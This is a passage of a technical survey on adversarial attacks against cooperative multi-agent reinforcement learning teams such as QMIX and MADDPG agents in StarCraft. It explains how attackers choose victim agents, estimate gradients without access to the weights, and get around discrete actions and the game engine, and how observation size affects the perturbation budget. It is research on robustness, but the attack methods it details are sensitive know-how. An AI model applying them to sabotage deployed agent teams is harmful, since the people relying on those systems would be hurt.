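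Strange joint actions are common early in training, but the memory holds only the latest 5,000 episodes, so the value network gradually stops learning from them. A sustained attack takes the team into states that the network has hardly seen, where its output is a guess based on more ordinary ones. The network can therefore fail in the way Lin and colleagues described.

Exploring more is a poor remedy with QMIX. For a family of simple payoff tables, Mahajan and colleagues showed that, within a fixed training time, a higher exploration rate makes QMIX less likely to learn the best joint action. The calculation above suggests why. More random behaviour moves the data towards equal weights on all joint actions, so the monotonic fit loses accuracy on the ones that matter to fit the rest. An attacker who can run the team could instead force mistakes, record what follows and train a separate value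 network on the recordings.

### Critics that see actions and critics that see only states

Many cooperative methods other than QMIX train a policy for each agent alongside a critic. The critic's inputs affect what an attacker can learn from it.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) contrasts the critics of several common methods. In MADDPG, each agent's critic takes the state and all agents' actions as input, so an attacker can change only the victim's action and measure the change in value. These critics have no monotonicity constraint, so they could reproduce the payoffs 10, 0, 0 and 6 exactly.

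MADDPG's critics also value an action according to the team's current policies rather than perfect play, which matters if the team is unreliable. Suppose the two agents in the lever task press together in only half of their attempts. A miss at step 9 then leaves an expected return of 5, so the critic would show a loss of 5, while a value based on perfect play would show none. The difference disappears for a well-trained pair, because they reliably press together at the next step and the critic again shows no loss for a miss at step 1.

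MAPPO's critic takes in only the state. It can tell the attacker that a situation is promising, but not which action would spoil it. To compare two actions, the attacker has to predict the next state after each one and compute

$$r + \gamma V(s') ,$$

which requires a simulator or a learned model of the battle, including the teammates' and the enemies' moves. The attack on the Walker2d robot ran into the same limitation.

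### Choosing the victims

So far, the attacker's victim has been fixed. With five agents, an attacker can find the best single victim in at most five trials, and there are only ten possible pairs. In a large team, choosing the victims becomes a separate problem, because there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who take over $k$ of $N$ agents and give them harmful policies.

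They proved that finding the worst group is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The proof starts from the maximum coverage problem, in which one has to pick $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Computer scientists had already established that this problem is NP-hard. The proof turns any such collection into a team:

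1. Each set $S_i$ becomes an agent, and the undisturbed team earns one point for every element in the full set of elements $E$.
2. An agent that the attacker takes over disables all the elements in its set.
3. If the attacker takes over the group $K$, the remaining reward is

$$R(K) = |E| - \Big| \bigcup_{i \in K} S_i \Big| .$$

The worst $k$ agents are then exactly the best $k$ sets, so a fast method for finding them would also solve maximum coverage.

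Choosing which agents to attack is difficult because agents can control some of the same elements. Suppose agent 1 controls elements 1, 2, 3 and 4, agent 2 controls 1, 2 and 5, and agent 3 controls 3, 4 and 6. Attacking agent 1 does the most damage if the attacker can choose only one agent. But attacking agents 2 and 3 together disables all six elements, while attacking agent 1 and either of the others disables only five. An attacker who ranks the agents individually and picks the top two therefore misses the best attack.

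The result concerns the hardest cases of a deliberately constructed environment. It does not show that a typical team is hard to analyse, and it does not hinder an attacker who wants one victim in a team of five.

For large teams, Li and colleagues avoid training a new adversary for every candidate group. From recordings of the undisturbed team, they learn a value function with a built-in penalty for attacks. Write $c_i$ for the share of agent $i$'s behaviour that the attacker controls, and $\bar{c}$ for the average share across the team. At every step, the method lowers the usual value by

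$$(c_i + \bar{c} + c_i \bar{c}) \, \| Q^i \|_q ,$$

where $\|Q^i\|_q$ is a norm of the agent's Q-values. The three terms stand for the agent's own failure, the failure of others, and the combination of the two. The attacker then adds victims one at a time, either by taking the agent with the largest predicted damage or by learning a selection rule through reinforcement learning. The learned rule can pass over an agent like agent 1 if a better pair is available.

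The experiments tested the method in 18 settings with 50 to 400 agents, including simulated battles, taxi fleets and a rule-based model of moving swarms. One of its two versions did the most damage in 17 of them. In one battle, the attacker took over 18 of the victim team's 144 agents. The team's reward was 731 under random selection, 650 under the best earlier method, 611 under the greedy version and 505 under learned selection.

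The predicted damage correlated strongly with the damage that trained adversaries then caused, at 0.97 in the battles and 0.91 in the taxi task. This is a good result for such a simple penalty. However, the penalty grows if one adds the same constant to all of an agent's Q-values, even though this doesn't change which actions are harmful or by how much. The method may work partly because agents with high values, such as those at the front of a battle or near the busiest taxi area, also tend to be the ones that matter most. The tests gave the attacker complete control over the victims' actions, which an attacker who can only make small changes to observations may not achieve.

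### When agents disagree about the return

Teams can also fail without any attacker, and states where they do so might be good places to strike. Gross and colleagues look for such states by comparing the agents' own expectations. If each agent has learned to predict the same shared reward, their best Q-values should roughly agree. The total disagreement in state $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big| \max_{a} Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j, a) \Big| ,$$

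where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation. The state has a "Q-value gap" if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about one starting state in ten qualifies, then ran only the episodes that began with a gap.

In a task where one agent has to tell another which landmark to approach, 5.0% of randomly chosen episodes counted as failures when the agents had trained separately, compared with 11.4% of episodes that began with a gap. A genetic search for bad starting positions reached 10.8% by itself and 22.7% when combined with the gap. The method made no useful difference in a game with a knight, a wizard and zombies, and in one version of a task where agents must spread out over landmarks, episodes with a gap failed less often than random ones (3.4% against 5.0%).

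Many failures also occur without any disagreement, since agents can agree on a wrong prediction. When the agents shared one network, 74% of the failures in a two-agent version of the landmark task and 85% of those in the zombie game had no gap at any step. In two hand-picked failed episodes with a gap, the agents expected returns of about −40 and −95, and the team received −83 and −107. These episodes don't show the typical error, but they show that trained agents can misjudge the return by a wide margin even when nobody interferes.

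An attacker cannot use the gap between agents' Q-values to work out which action to induce or how much that action would reduce the team reward. The gap also has little meaning for a QMIX team, where each agent's Q-values only rank its own actions, so two agents may have very different Q-values and still cooperate perfectly.

### What newer methods repair

Several methods remove some or all of QMIX's restrictions to help teams find better joint actions, but this does not always make it easier to tell how much a mistake lowers the team reward.

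Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic form but weights the fitting errors differently. In one of its two schemes, a joint action has full weight if the fit underestimates it and a small weight $\alpha$ otherwise. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the fit always has its maximum at the truly best joint action. However, the estimate can become less accurate for an attacker. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fit for the payoffs 10, 0, 0 and 6 changes from 10, 2, 2, 2 to 10, 5, 5, 5. The estimated drop in payoff from one agent's mistake then shrinks from 8 to 5, although the true drop is 10. Weighted QMIX also trains a second value network without the monotonic restriction, and an attacker with access to both should use that one.

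Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a layer to VDN or QMIX that lets the joint value take any form in which the agents' separate choices still lead to the best joint action. In their method, QFIX, this value is

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}) \, f(d_1, \dots, d_n) + b(\mathbf{h}) .$$

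Here $\mathbf{h}$ contains the agents' histories, and $d_i$ is the Q-value of agent $i$'s action minus the agent's highest Q-value, so it is zero or negative. $f$ is zero if all the $d_i$ are zero and negative otherwise, $w$ is a positive weight that can differ for every joint action, and $b$ is the value of the best joint action. For the two-agent example, let $b = 10$, let $d_i$ be 0 for A and −1 for B, and let $f$ be their sum. A weight of 10 for the mixed pairs and 2 for (B, B) then gives them values of exactly 0 and 6, respectively. The method improved on VDN and QMIX in SMACv2 and in a cooperative cooking game.

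*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drops the restriction altogether, letting the mixing network combine the Q-values in any way. It proves that, in games with a single state, learning still moves away from solutions in which the agents' separate choices miss the best joint action. In a game that pays 12 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise, QMIX valued the best joint action at −12, while the unrestricted network learned every payoff correctly. The method also replaces the maximum Q-value in the training target with the value of the joint action that the team took next. Of these repairs, only this one addresses the assumption of perfect play, and it still assumes that the team behaves as it did in training.

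Tao and colleagues explain why some earlier repairs still settle on poor joint actions. Weighted QMIX can move away from the best joint action after finding it, and QPLEX, another method with a more flexible form, can get stuck on worse ones. Their own method works in rounds, each of which gives credit only for improvements on the previous round's choice and sets the value of everything else to zero. This helps the team move towards the best joint action, but it also gives every harmful joint action the same value in the later rounds. The information an attacker needs remains only in a separate network that estimates the value of joint actions, and that network learns from targets that assume the team chooses well at the next step.

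These examples prove that $Q_{tot}$ can misjudge mistakes. How large the errors are in a trained StarCraft team has to be measured, and the available comparisons give only indirect evidence. Tao and colleagues found QMIX among the best methods in three SMAC scenarios, while Weighted QMIX and QPLEX were among the best in only one each, which suggests that the monotonic form does little harm there. Hu and colleagues report that their unrestricted version won more often than QMIX on three SMAC maps, but they had also changed the training target and the exploration method. Win rates are also a weak test, because a team plays well as long as its values rank the best action first, however wrong they are about the others. A direct test would force one agent of a trained team into a mistake, play the battle to its end and compare the lost reward with the loss that $Q_{tot}$ predicted, much as Li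 and colleagues did for their own value function in large teams.

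## Theory of gradients: which parts of the system are differentiable

An attacker who knows which actions would hurt the team still has to find a change to the observation that causes them. One backward pass through an image classifier shows how to change each input, but for a team the same calculation would have to run from the observation through the rest of the battle to the team return.

### From one observation to the team return

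Suppose the attacker perturbs one Stalker's observation in 2s3z at a single step. The effect then passes through five links:

1. The Stalker's network turns the observation into Q-values. Backpropagation gives the derivative of each Q-value with respect to all 96 inputs. The attacker needs the weights and, because the network is recurrent, the memory it has built up from earlier steps.
2. The Stalker takes the action with the highest Q-value. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the argmax is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties.
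3. The game engine carries out every unit's action and produces the next state. StarCraft II provides no derivatives. Even a differentiable engine would have none with respect to the Stalker's action, because nothing lies between "attack" and "move north".
4. The game computes the reward, which jumps at each kill and at a win. The attacker can observe the reward but can't differentiate it.
5. The new state gives all five agents new observations, with further jumps when a unit leaves someone's sight range. Their networks and argmaxes follow, and the cycle repeats until the battle ends.

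The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the way. For the victim $v$ it would read

$$\frac{dR}{do^v} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial u^v} \cdot \frac{\partial u^v}{\partial Q_v} \cdot \frac{\partial Q_v}{\partial o^v} .$$

An attacker with the weights can compute the derivative of the Q-values with respect to the observation, but the derivative of the chosen action with respect to the Q-values is zero, and the derivative of the return with respect to the action does not exist. If a perturbation lowers the Stalker's Q-value for attacking from 6.1 to 6.05 while stepping back stays at 5.9, the Stalker still attacks and the return stays the same. Once the two values cross, the Stalker steps back and the return may jump. The network's memory carries the perturbation into later steps, but it affects the return there only if it changes an action. The attacker therefore can't use a gradient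 of the return to find the nearest jump.

### The claim that QMIX is non-differentiable

Rashid and colleagues train QMIX end to end by minimising the squared error of $Q_{tot}$, which requires derivatives from $Q_{tot}$ back through the mixing network into every agent's network. QMIX's monotonic condition also constrains a derivative. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) is therefore wrong, taken literally, to call QMIX's joint action-value network non-differentiable. Lin and colleagues make a narrower claim, attributing the difficulty of estimating the team reward to operations such as computing a maximum.

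QMIX takes the absolute value of its mixing weights to keep them non-negative, and the absolute value has no derivative at zero. Other networks compute these weights from the state, so the path from an agent's Q-value to $Q_{tot}$ doesn't pass through the absolute value. Most neural networks contain isolated points with no derivative, and backpropagation works well enough with them.

A maximum is just as harmless. *$\lambda_S$* (2020), a paper on the theory of differentiable programming, describes how its derivative depends on which entry is the largest. With Q-values of 6.1, 5.9 and 3.0, raising the first by 0.01 raises the maximum by 0.01, while raising either of the others by 0.01 does not change it. The maximum in QMIX's training target does not disturb training either, because the algorithm computes the target with a copy of the networks that it holds constant. But the gradient of a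 maximum is of little use to an attacker, because it shows how to lower the highest Q-value, and the agent still chooses the same action if all the Q-values fall equally.

The attacker also doesn't need a gradient to use the mixing network. For one of their baselines, Lin and colleagues drop the maximum and feed the Q-value of each available action through the mixing network in turn, which takes at most ten forward passes for a living agent in 2s3z. Once the attacker has chosen a victim, even these passes are unnecessary, because the monotonic condition means that the action with the victim's lowest Q-value also gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$, apart from ties.

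Zhou and Liu concede that VDN, which adds up the Q-values, is differentiable, but note that gradient methods still can't find the worst joint action because the actions are discrete. They also point out that developers do not deploy the joint network. These two points describe the difficulty more precisely than the label "non-differentiable" does. Gradients can't pass through the discrete choice of action or the game engine, and the mixing network is missing from the deployed system.

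A team of five agents makes up to 250 discrete choices in a 50-step battle, more than a single DQN agent makes, but one such choice is enough to stop backpropagation.

### What changes with continuous actions

Many robots have continuous actions, such as the torque on each joint. The policy then computes the action directly as $u^v = \mu_v(o^v)$, and a small change in the observation usually changes the action slightly. With a critic that takes in every agent's action, as in MADDPG, the attacker can use

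$$\nabla_{o^v} Q = \Big( \frac{\partial \mu_v}{\partial o^v} \Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{u^v} Q(s, u^1, \dots, u^n) .$$

Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht explain in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG* (2023) that the second factor exists for continuous actions but not for discrete ones. MADDPG trains its policies by following this gradient upwards, and an attacker can follow it downwards. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) describes two attacks on single agents. One uses the Q-function in this way, and the other needs only the policy and pushes the action as far as possible from the original.

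The critic only estimates the return from the rest of the episode. To differentiate the actual return, the attacker needs a differentiable simulator, which some cooperative tasks have. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) used VMAS, a simulator of simple moving agents, to compute exact gradients through whole episodes. The researchers used these gradients to adjust the task's reward function during training. This took about 25% longer than training with a fixed reward function. They note that the method does not work directly with non-smooth physics or black-box components.

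Exact derivatives can also give a wrong gradient. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that discontinuities, such as those from collisions, bias a gradient estimated by averaging derivatives over many simulated runs. Suppose a team earns a bonus of 10 if its damage exceeds an enemy's remaining health, and damage minus health is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the average damage then increases the expected bonus at a rate of 3.99 points per unit. However, the bonus is constant on either side of the threshold, so its derivative is zero in practically every run, and the estimated gradient is zero instead of 3.99.

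Smoothing the jump does not fully solve the problem. If the bonus rises in a straight line over an interval of 0.01, its slope there is 1,000, and the gradient is correct when averaged over many runs. However, 67% of batches of 100 runs have no run in the interval and so give a gradient of exactly zero, with no sign of an error in the data. The attacker can instead multiply each run's bonus by the difference between the damage and its average, which requires no derivative of the game. With 100 runs, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.6, compared with 6.3 for the smoothed gradient.

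It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, mixed derivative-based and derivative-free estimates, giving more weight to whichever varied less at each time step. Their method worked well on standard robot-control tasks even though it did not test for jumps. They also cite earlier findings that gradient variance in chaotic systems can explode as episodes get longer, which would be a problem for anyone differentiating through a whole battle.

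### When the attacker can't read the weights

Different workarounds repair different links. If only the agent network's weights are hidden, the attacker can estimate its gradient by finite differences, which means raising and lowering one input at a time by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} \approx \frac{L(o + \delta e_j) - L(o - \delta e_j)}{2\delta} ,$$

where $e_j$ is 1 at entry $j$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per input number.

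| Observation | Input numbers | Queries for one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d robot | 17 | 34 |
| Stalker in 2s3z | 96 | 192 |
| One Atari frame, 84 by 84 | 7,056 | 14,112 |
| Stack of four such frames | 28,224 | 56,448 |
| Colour image, 299 by 299 | 268,203 | 536,406 |

At one millisecond per query, estimating a gradient would take about 0.2 seconds for the Stalker and 56 seconds for the four frames. An iterated attack with ten steps would take ten times as long in each case. Short observations therefore make it much faster to work around a missing gradient, although Lin and colleagues list them as an obstacle.

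Attackers of image-based systems have to limit their queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked image classifiers by estimating the gradient for only a few pixel values at a time. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried finite differences on agents, first sampling random pixels and then concentrating on the neighbours of those with large gradients. In a driving simulation, this reduced the number of queries per image from 14,112 to between about 1,200 and 6,100, with a similar effect on the reward. They still considered it too slow for real-time attacks. The method relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. This is doubtful for a list of inputs, where a distance may stand next to a health value, but with only 96 inputs there is less need to reduce the number of queries.

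To estimate a gradient with finite differences, the attacker must see the agent's Q-values or action probabilities, not just its chosen action. If the attacker sees only that the Stalker attacks, nearly all 192 queries will return the same action and the estimated gradient will be zero, like the true derivative of the argmax. Each query also has to start from the same memory, and repeatedly querying a live recurrent agent would change that memory and distort the measurement.

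With a surrogate model, an attacker doesn't need to query the victim during the attack. Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to reproduce the victim's Q-values, after converting both sets of values to probabilities with a softmax, and then ran FGSM on it. In the driving simulation, this did more damage than perturbations computed on an independently trained policy. The 2025 adaptive perturbation attack on teams also relies on imitation. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* trains a surrogate from recordings alone, without extra queries to the victim. The attacker still has to collect data and train the surrogate, and the attack loses some strength because a perturbation that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim.

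### Getting past the discrete choice

An attacker who already has a target action can stop the calculation before the argmax and raise that action's Q-value relative to the others, so the second step of a two-step attack can use ordinary gradients. To carry the gradient past the argmax, into a critic or a model of the game, the attacker has to replace the argmax with a smooth substitute.

The Gumbel-softmax is a common one for policies that choose actions at random. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from the fact that drawing an action $a$ with probability $\pi_a$ is equivalent to adding random noise $g_a$ from a Gumbel distribution to each $\log \pi_a$ and taking the argmax. They then replace the argmax with a softmax:

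$$y_a = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_a + g_a)/T\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big((\log \pi_b + g_b)/T\big)} .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how closely this resembles a real choice. A QMIX agent does not choose at random after training, so the noise is unnecessary and the attacker can apply the softmax directly to the Q-values. For Q-values of 6.1, 5.9 and 3.0, a temperature of 0.1 gives weights of 0.88, 0.12 and almost zero, so there is almost no gradient towards walking north. A temperature of 10 gives 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. The gradient covers all three actions, but the weights describe a mixture that the Stalker cannot perform. The straight-through version uses the real action in the forward pass and the smooth weights only in the backward pass.

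The choice of approximation affects training. Tilbury and colleagues tested alternatives to MADDPG's usual Gumbel-softmax on nine cooperative grid-world tasks, and one raised returns by up to 55%. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents learned a version of 2s3z when the critic received softmax weights, but never succeeded when it received discrete actions. The researchers suspect that the gradients through the critic were too inaccurate. If so, an attacker may also get poor gradients from a critic trained only on discrete actions.

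### Getting past the game engine

Reinforcement learning needs the rewards but no derivative of the game. In its simplest form, the attacker draws the victim's actions from an adversarial policy $\pi_\theta$ and uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[ R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u) \big] ,$$

here written for a single action. The only derivative on the right is that of the attacker's own policy. Following it downwards makes actions that lead to low returns more likely. Jang and colleagues describe this estimator as unbiased but noisy, so the attacker may need a great many practice battles. Lin and colleagues used a DQN to learn the target actions, which also requires practice against the team.

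Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, consider such training impractical and resource-intensive, and replace the environment with a learned model of its dynamics. The model is a neural network that predicts the next state, so when actions are continuous, the attacker can differentiate the prediction with respect to the observation, through the policy. Training the model requires recorded states and actions, and its errors can accumulate if the attacker predicts many steps ahead. When actions are discrete, the attacker can feed each of the ten possible actions into the model.

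Evolutionary search also needs only inputs and outputs. It starts with random candidates, combines them into new ones and keeps those that score better. Zhou and Liu use it to pick victims and their actions, with 400 candidates per round. In a team the size of 2s3z, it saves little over trying every combination. There are only 1,000 ways to choose two of five agents and one of ten actions for each, which is fewer than the search evaluates in its initial set and two further rounds. It becomes worthwhile with more agents or more victims. Since the attacker can't replay the battle for each candidate, the search depends on a value function that is accurate for bad actions.

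### A missing gradient is not robustness

Research on image classifiers shows the risk of mistaking a missing gradient for robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within each defence's stated limits on the attacker.

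"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that change with random noise, and gradients that vanish or explode over long calculations. All three problems can occur in a cooperating team even if nobody designed a defence, because agents choose between discrete actions, some policies act at random, and a battle consists of many steps.

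Athalye and colleagues dealt with missing gradients by running the real system in the forward pass and using a differentiable approximation only in the backward pass, much as the straight-through estimator does. For example, if a developer rounds all of the Stalker's inputs to the nearest 0.05, the rounding has a derivative of zero, so FGSM gets no usable gradient. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and compute the backward pass as if the rounding left the inputs unchanged. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was much weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

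Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack without a perturbation budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

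These signs are useful, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case and so is not a conclusive test.

Evaluators of teams can also let an adversarial policy control the victim's actions directly, then compare the damage with that of an observation attack. Perturbing observations can only influence which actions the victim takes, so it can do no more damage than the best direct control. If a perturbation attack with a very large budget does far less damage, the most likely explanation is that the attack is weak, although some networks may never choose the required action for any observation within the allowed range.

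## Theory and image experiments on input dimension: why short observations leave less room

An attacker with the right target action and an exact gradient must still keep the perturbation within a budget. Lin and colleagues argue that this is harder when the observation has few dimensions, but they give no derivation. Researchers have studied the effect of input size in more detail in image classifiers, and the basic argument can be shown with a single neuron.

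### Many small changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs with weights $w_j$. An attacker who may change every input by up to $\epsilon$ raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

$$\epsilon \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j| .$$

Developers usually start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that its outputs stay in the same range. The typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the shift, a sum of $d$ such terms, grows as $\sqrt{d}$. If weights had the same typical size in every network, the shift would grow in proportion to $d$.

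The table assumes normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, for which the average shift is about $0.8\,\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

| Observation | Inputs | Shift if every input changes by 0.01 | Change per input that shifts the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d robot | 17 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Stalker in 2s3z | 96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Stack of four Atari frames | 28,224 | 1.34 | 0.007 |
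| Colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 3.10 | 0.003 |

A worst-case perturbation with the same change per input moves the score about 17 times as far for the Atari agent as for the Stalker. If each input instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about $\epsilon$, however many inputs there are. A worst-case perturbation therefore moves the score about 134 times as far as noise of the same size for the Atari agent, and about 8 times as far for the Stalker.

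The factor of 17 applies only to an L-infinity budget, which limits each input separately. With a fixed L2 budget, the largest possible shift is $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is about 1 for any $d$. With a fixed L1 budget, the best attack puts the whole perturbation on the input with the largest weight. This weight tends to be larger when there are fewer inputs, so a short observation would even help the attacker. Whether low dimensionality is an obstacle thus depends partly on which norm is used to measure the perturbation.

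### From one neuron to trained networks

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the argument to deep networks. A small perturbation with an Lp budget of $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about

$$\epsilon \, \|\nabla_o L\|_q , \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1 .$$

They proved that the norm in this expression grows as $d^{1/q - 1/2}$, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. For an L-infinity budget, $q$ is 1 and the growth is again $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem covers feedforward networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes random weights with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. These assumptions describe a network before training and no longer hold afterwards.

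The researchers therefore also tested trained networks, using CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side. They enlarged the images by copying pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by up to 64 without adding information. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became easier to fool, while their accuracy on undisturbed images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

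The copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability in this experiment must come from the networks and their training. Real detail can help the defender. On photographs with a true resolution of 256 × 256 pixels, PGD-trained networks combined accuracy and robustness better at full size than on shrunken versions.

A QMIX agent is recurrent and learns Q-values, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Its reasoning about the first layer still seems relevant, because each neuron in that layer sums many weighted inputs.

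### Distances in many dimensions

Another explanation is based on the geometry of the input space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered data inside a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per input value. In many dimensions, nearly all of the cube's volume lies close to any region that fills half of it, an example of concentration of measure. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, most points in that class should therefore lie near a different class.

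To turn this into a guarantee, the researchers assume that the probability density of the class never exceeds some number $U$. A random example from the class is then either already misclassified or can be pushed into another class by a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2 \pi \epsilon} .$$

This version includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). For evenly spread data, $U$ is 1, and $\epsilon = 1$ gives a probability of at least 99.3%. The formula doesn't contain $d$, but as $d$ grows, a distance of 1 spread evenly over the inputs changes each one less. The change per input is 0.10 with 96 inputs and 0.006 with 28,224.

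Real data are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee disappears if $U$ is large enough. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. They proved that fooling every possible classifier then requires a perturbation with $b$ times the L2 norm. The image's L2 norm also grows by a factor of $b$, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. Ordinary classifiers were easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attribute to the training process. CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits, although both had about 3,100 inputs, so the complexity of the data matters as well as the number of inputs.

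The theorem cannot be used to show that adversarial examples exist in SMAC. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, its formula gives a negative probability even for evenly spread data. Some entries in an agent's observation also take only a few separate values, so the data do not have the finite density that the theorem assumes. The agent may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### The same photographs at four sizes

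Comparing digits with photographs changes the task as well as the number of inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the same high-resolution images to four sizes. Their three datasets contain images of vegetable seeds, images of food, and computer-generated pictures, which the classifier must trace to one of ten image generators. They trained 192 networks, each for a single image size, using four architectures and four defence settings, one of which was no defence.

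For each network, they measured the smallest mean squared change per input at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table gives this number for the most robust network at each size, in millionths, with inputs ranging from 0 to 1. It also shows how many times larger the number was when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, averaged over the target classes.

| | 64 pixels a side (12,288 inputs) | 128 pixels (49,152) | 256 pixels (196,608) | 400 pixels (480,000) |
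|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds: untargeted | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Seeds: targeted ÷ untargeted | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food: untargeted | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food: targeted ÷ untargeted | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Generators: untargeted | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Generators: targeted ÷ untargeted | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

From the smallest to the largest images, the required squared change fell by a factor of about 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 22 for generators. The typical change per input, which is the square root, fell by factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.7. The largest images have 39 times as many inputs, so under the linear argument it should have fallen by a factor of about 6.2. It fell by less than that, at least for the most robust networks. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common type of network, the factor was 2.8 on food and 11.5 on generators.

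As with the linear argument, the result depends on the choice of norm. The L2 norm of the whole perturbation did not fall, and for seeds it rose from 2.9 to 4.6 because the smaller changes were spread over many more inputs.

The researchers also found that each class of images occupies a share of the cube that shrinks at least exponentially as the number of inputs grows. With their measurements, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a negative probability, so it can't predict anything here. Attacks still became easier as the number of inputs grew, and the researchers don't determine whether the geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

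This trend may not continue down to very short inputs. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized images from three datasets and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew. But robustness was also worse when the images were very small, under every attack they tried except one by Carlini and Wagner. They suspect overfitting, since accuracy on undisturbed images fell too.

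### The extra cost of a particular wrong action

The two-step attack on teams is targeted, so the ratios in the table matter more for it than the general trend. They compare the perturbation needed to force a chosen wrong class with the perturbation needed to force any wrong class. For food, the ratio fell steadily as the images grew. For seeds it rose slightly at the end, and for generators it ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute such exceptions mainly to numerical fluctuations, because the perturbations were tiny by then. For the hardest target class, the ratio reached about 6.5.

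They also offer a theoretical reason for the trend. If the target class fills at least a share $V$ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra L2 distance of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/V)}{\pi}} .$$

If 11 actions have equal shares, this distance is 0.87 for each action. That is 9% of the cube's diagonal with 96 inputs, but only 0.5% with 28,224. The argument again assumes that the data are not extremely concentrated, an assumption that failed for the images.

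If the trend extends to short observations, they should weaken a two-step attack more than an untargeted one. But the smallest images in the study have 128 times as many inputs as the Stalker's observation, so this is a long extrapolation.

The linear argument gives a different result. It treats the Stalker's Q-values of 6.1, 5.9 and 3.0 as separate weighted sums of the inputs, with random weights of the usual size. Making the Stalker step back means closing a gap of 0.2, and sending it north means closing one of 3.1. The second takes 15.5 times the change per input, whatever the number of inputs. The two changes are about 0.001 and 0.016 per input with 28,224 inputs, and about 0.018 and 0.28 with 96.

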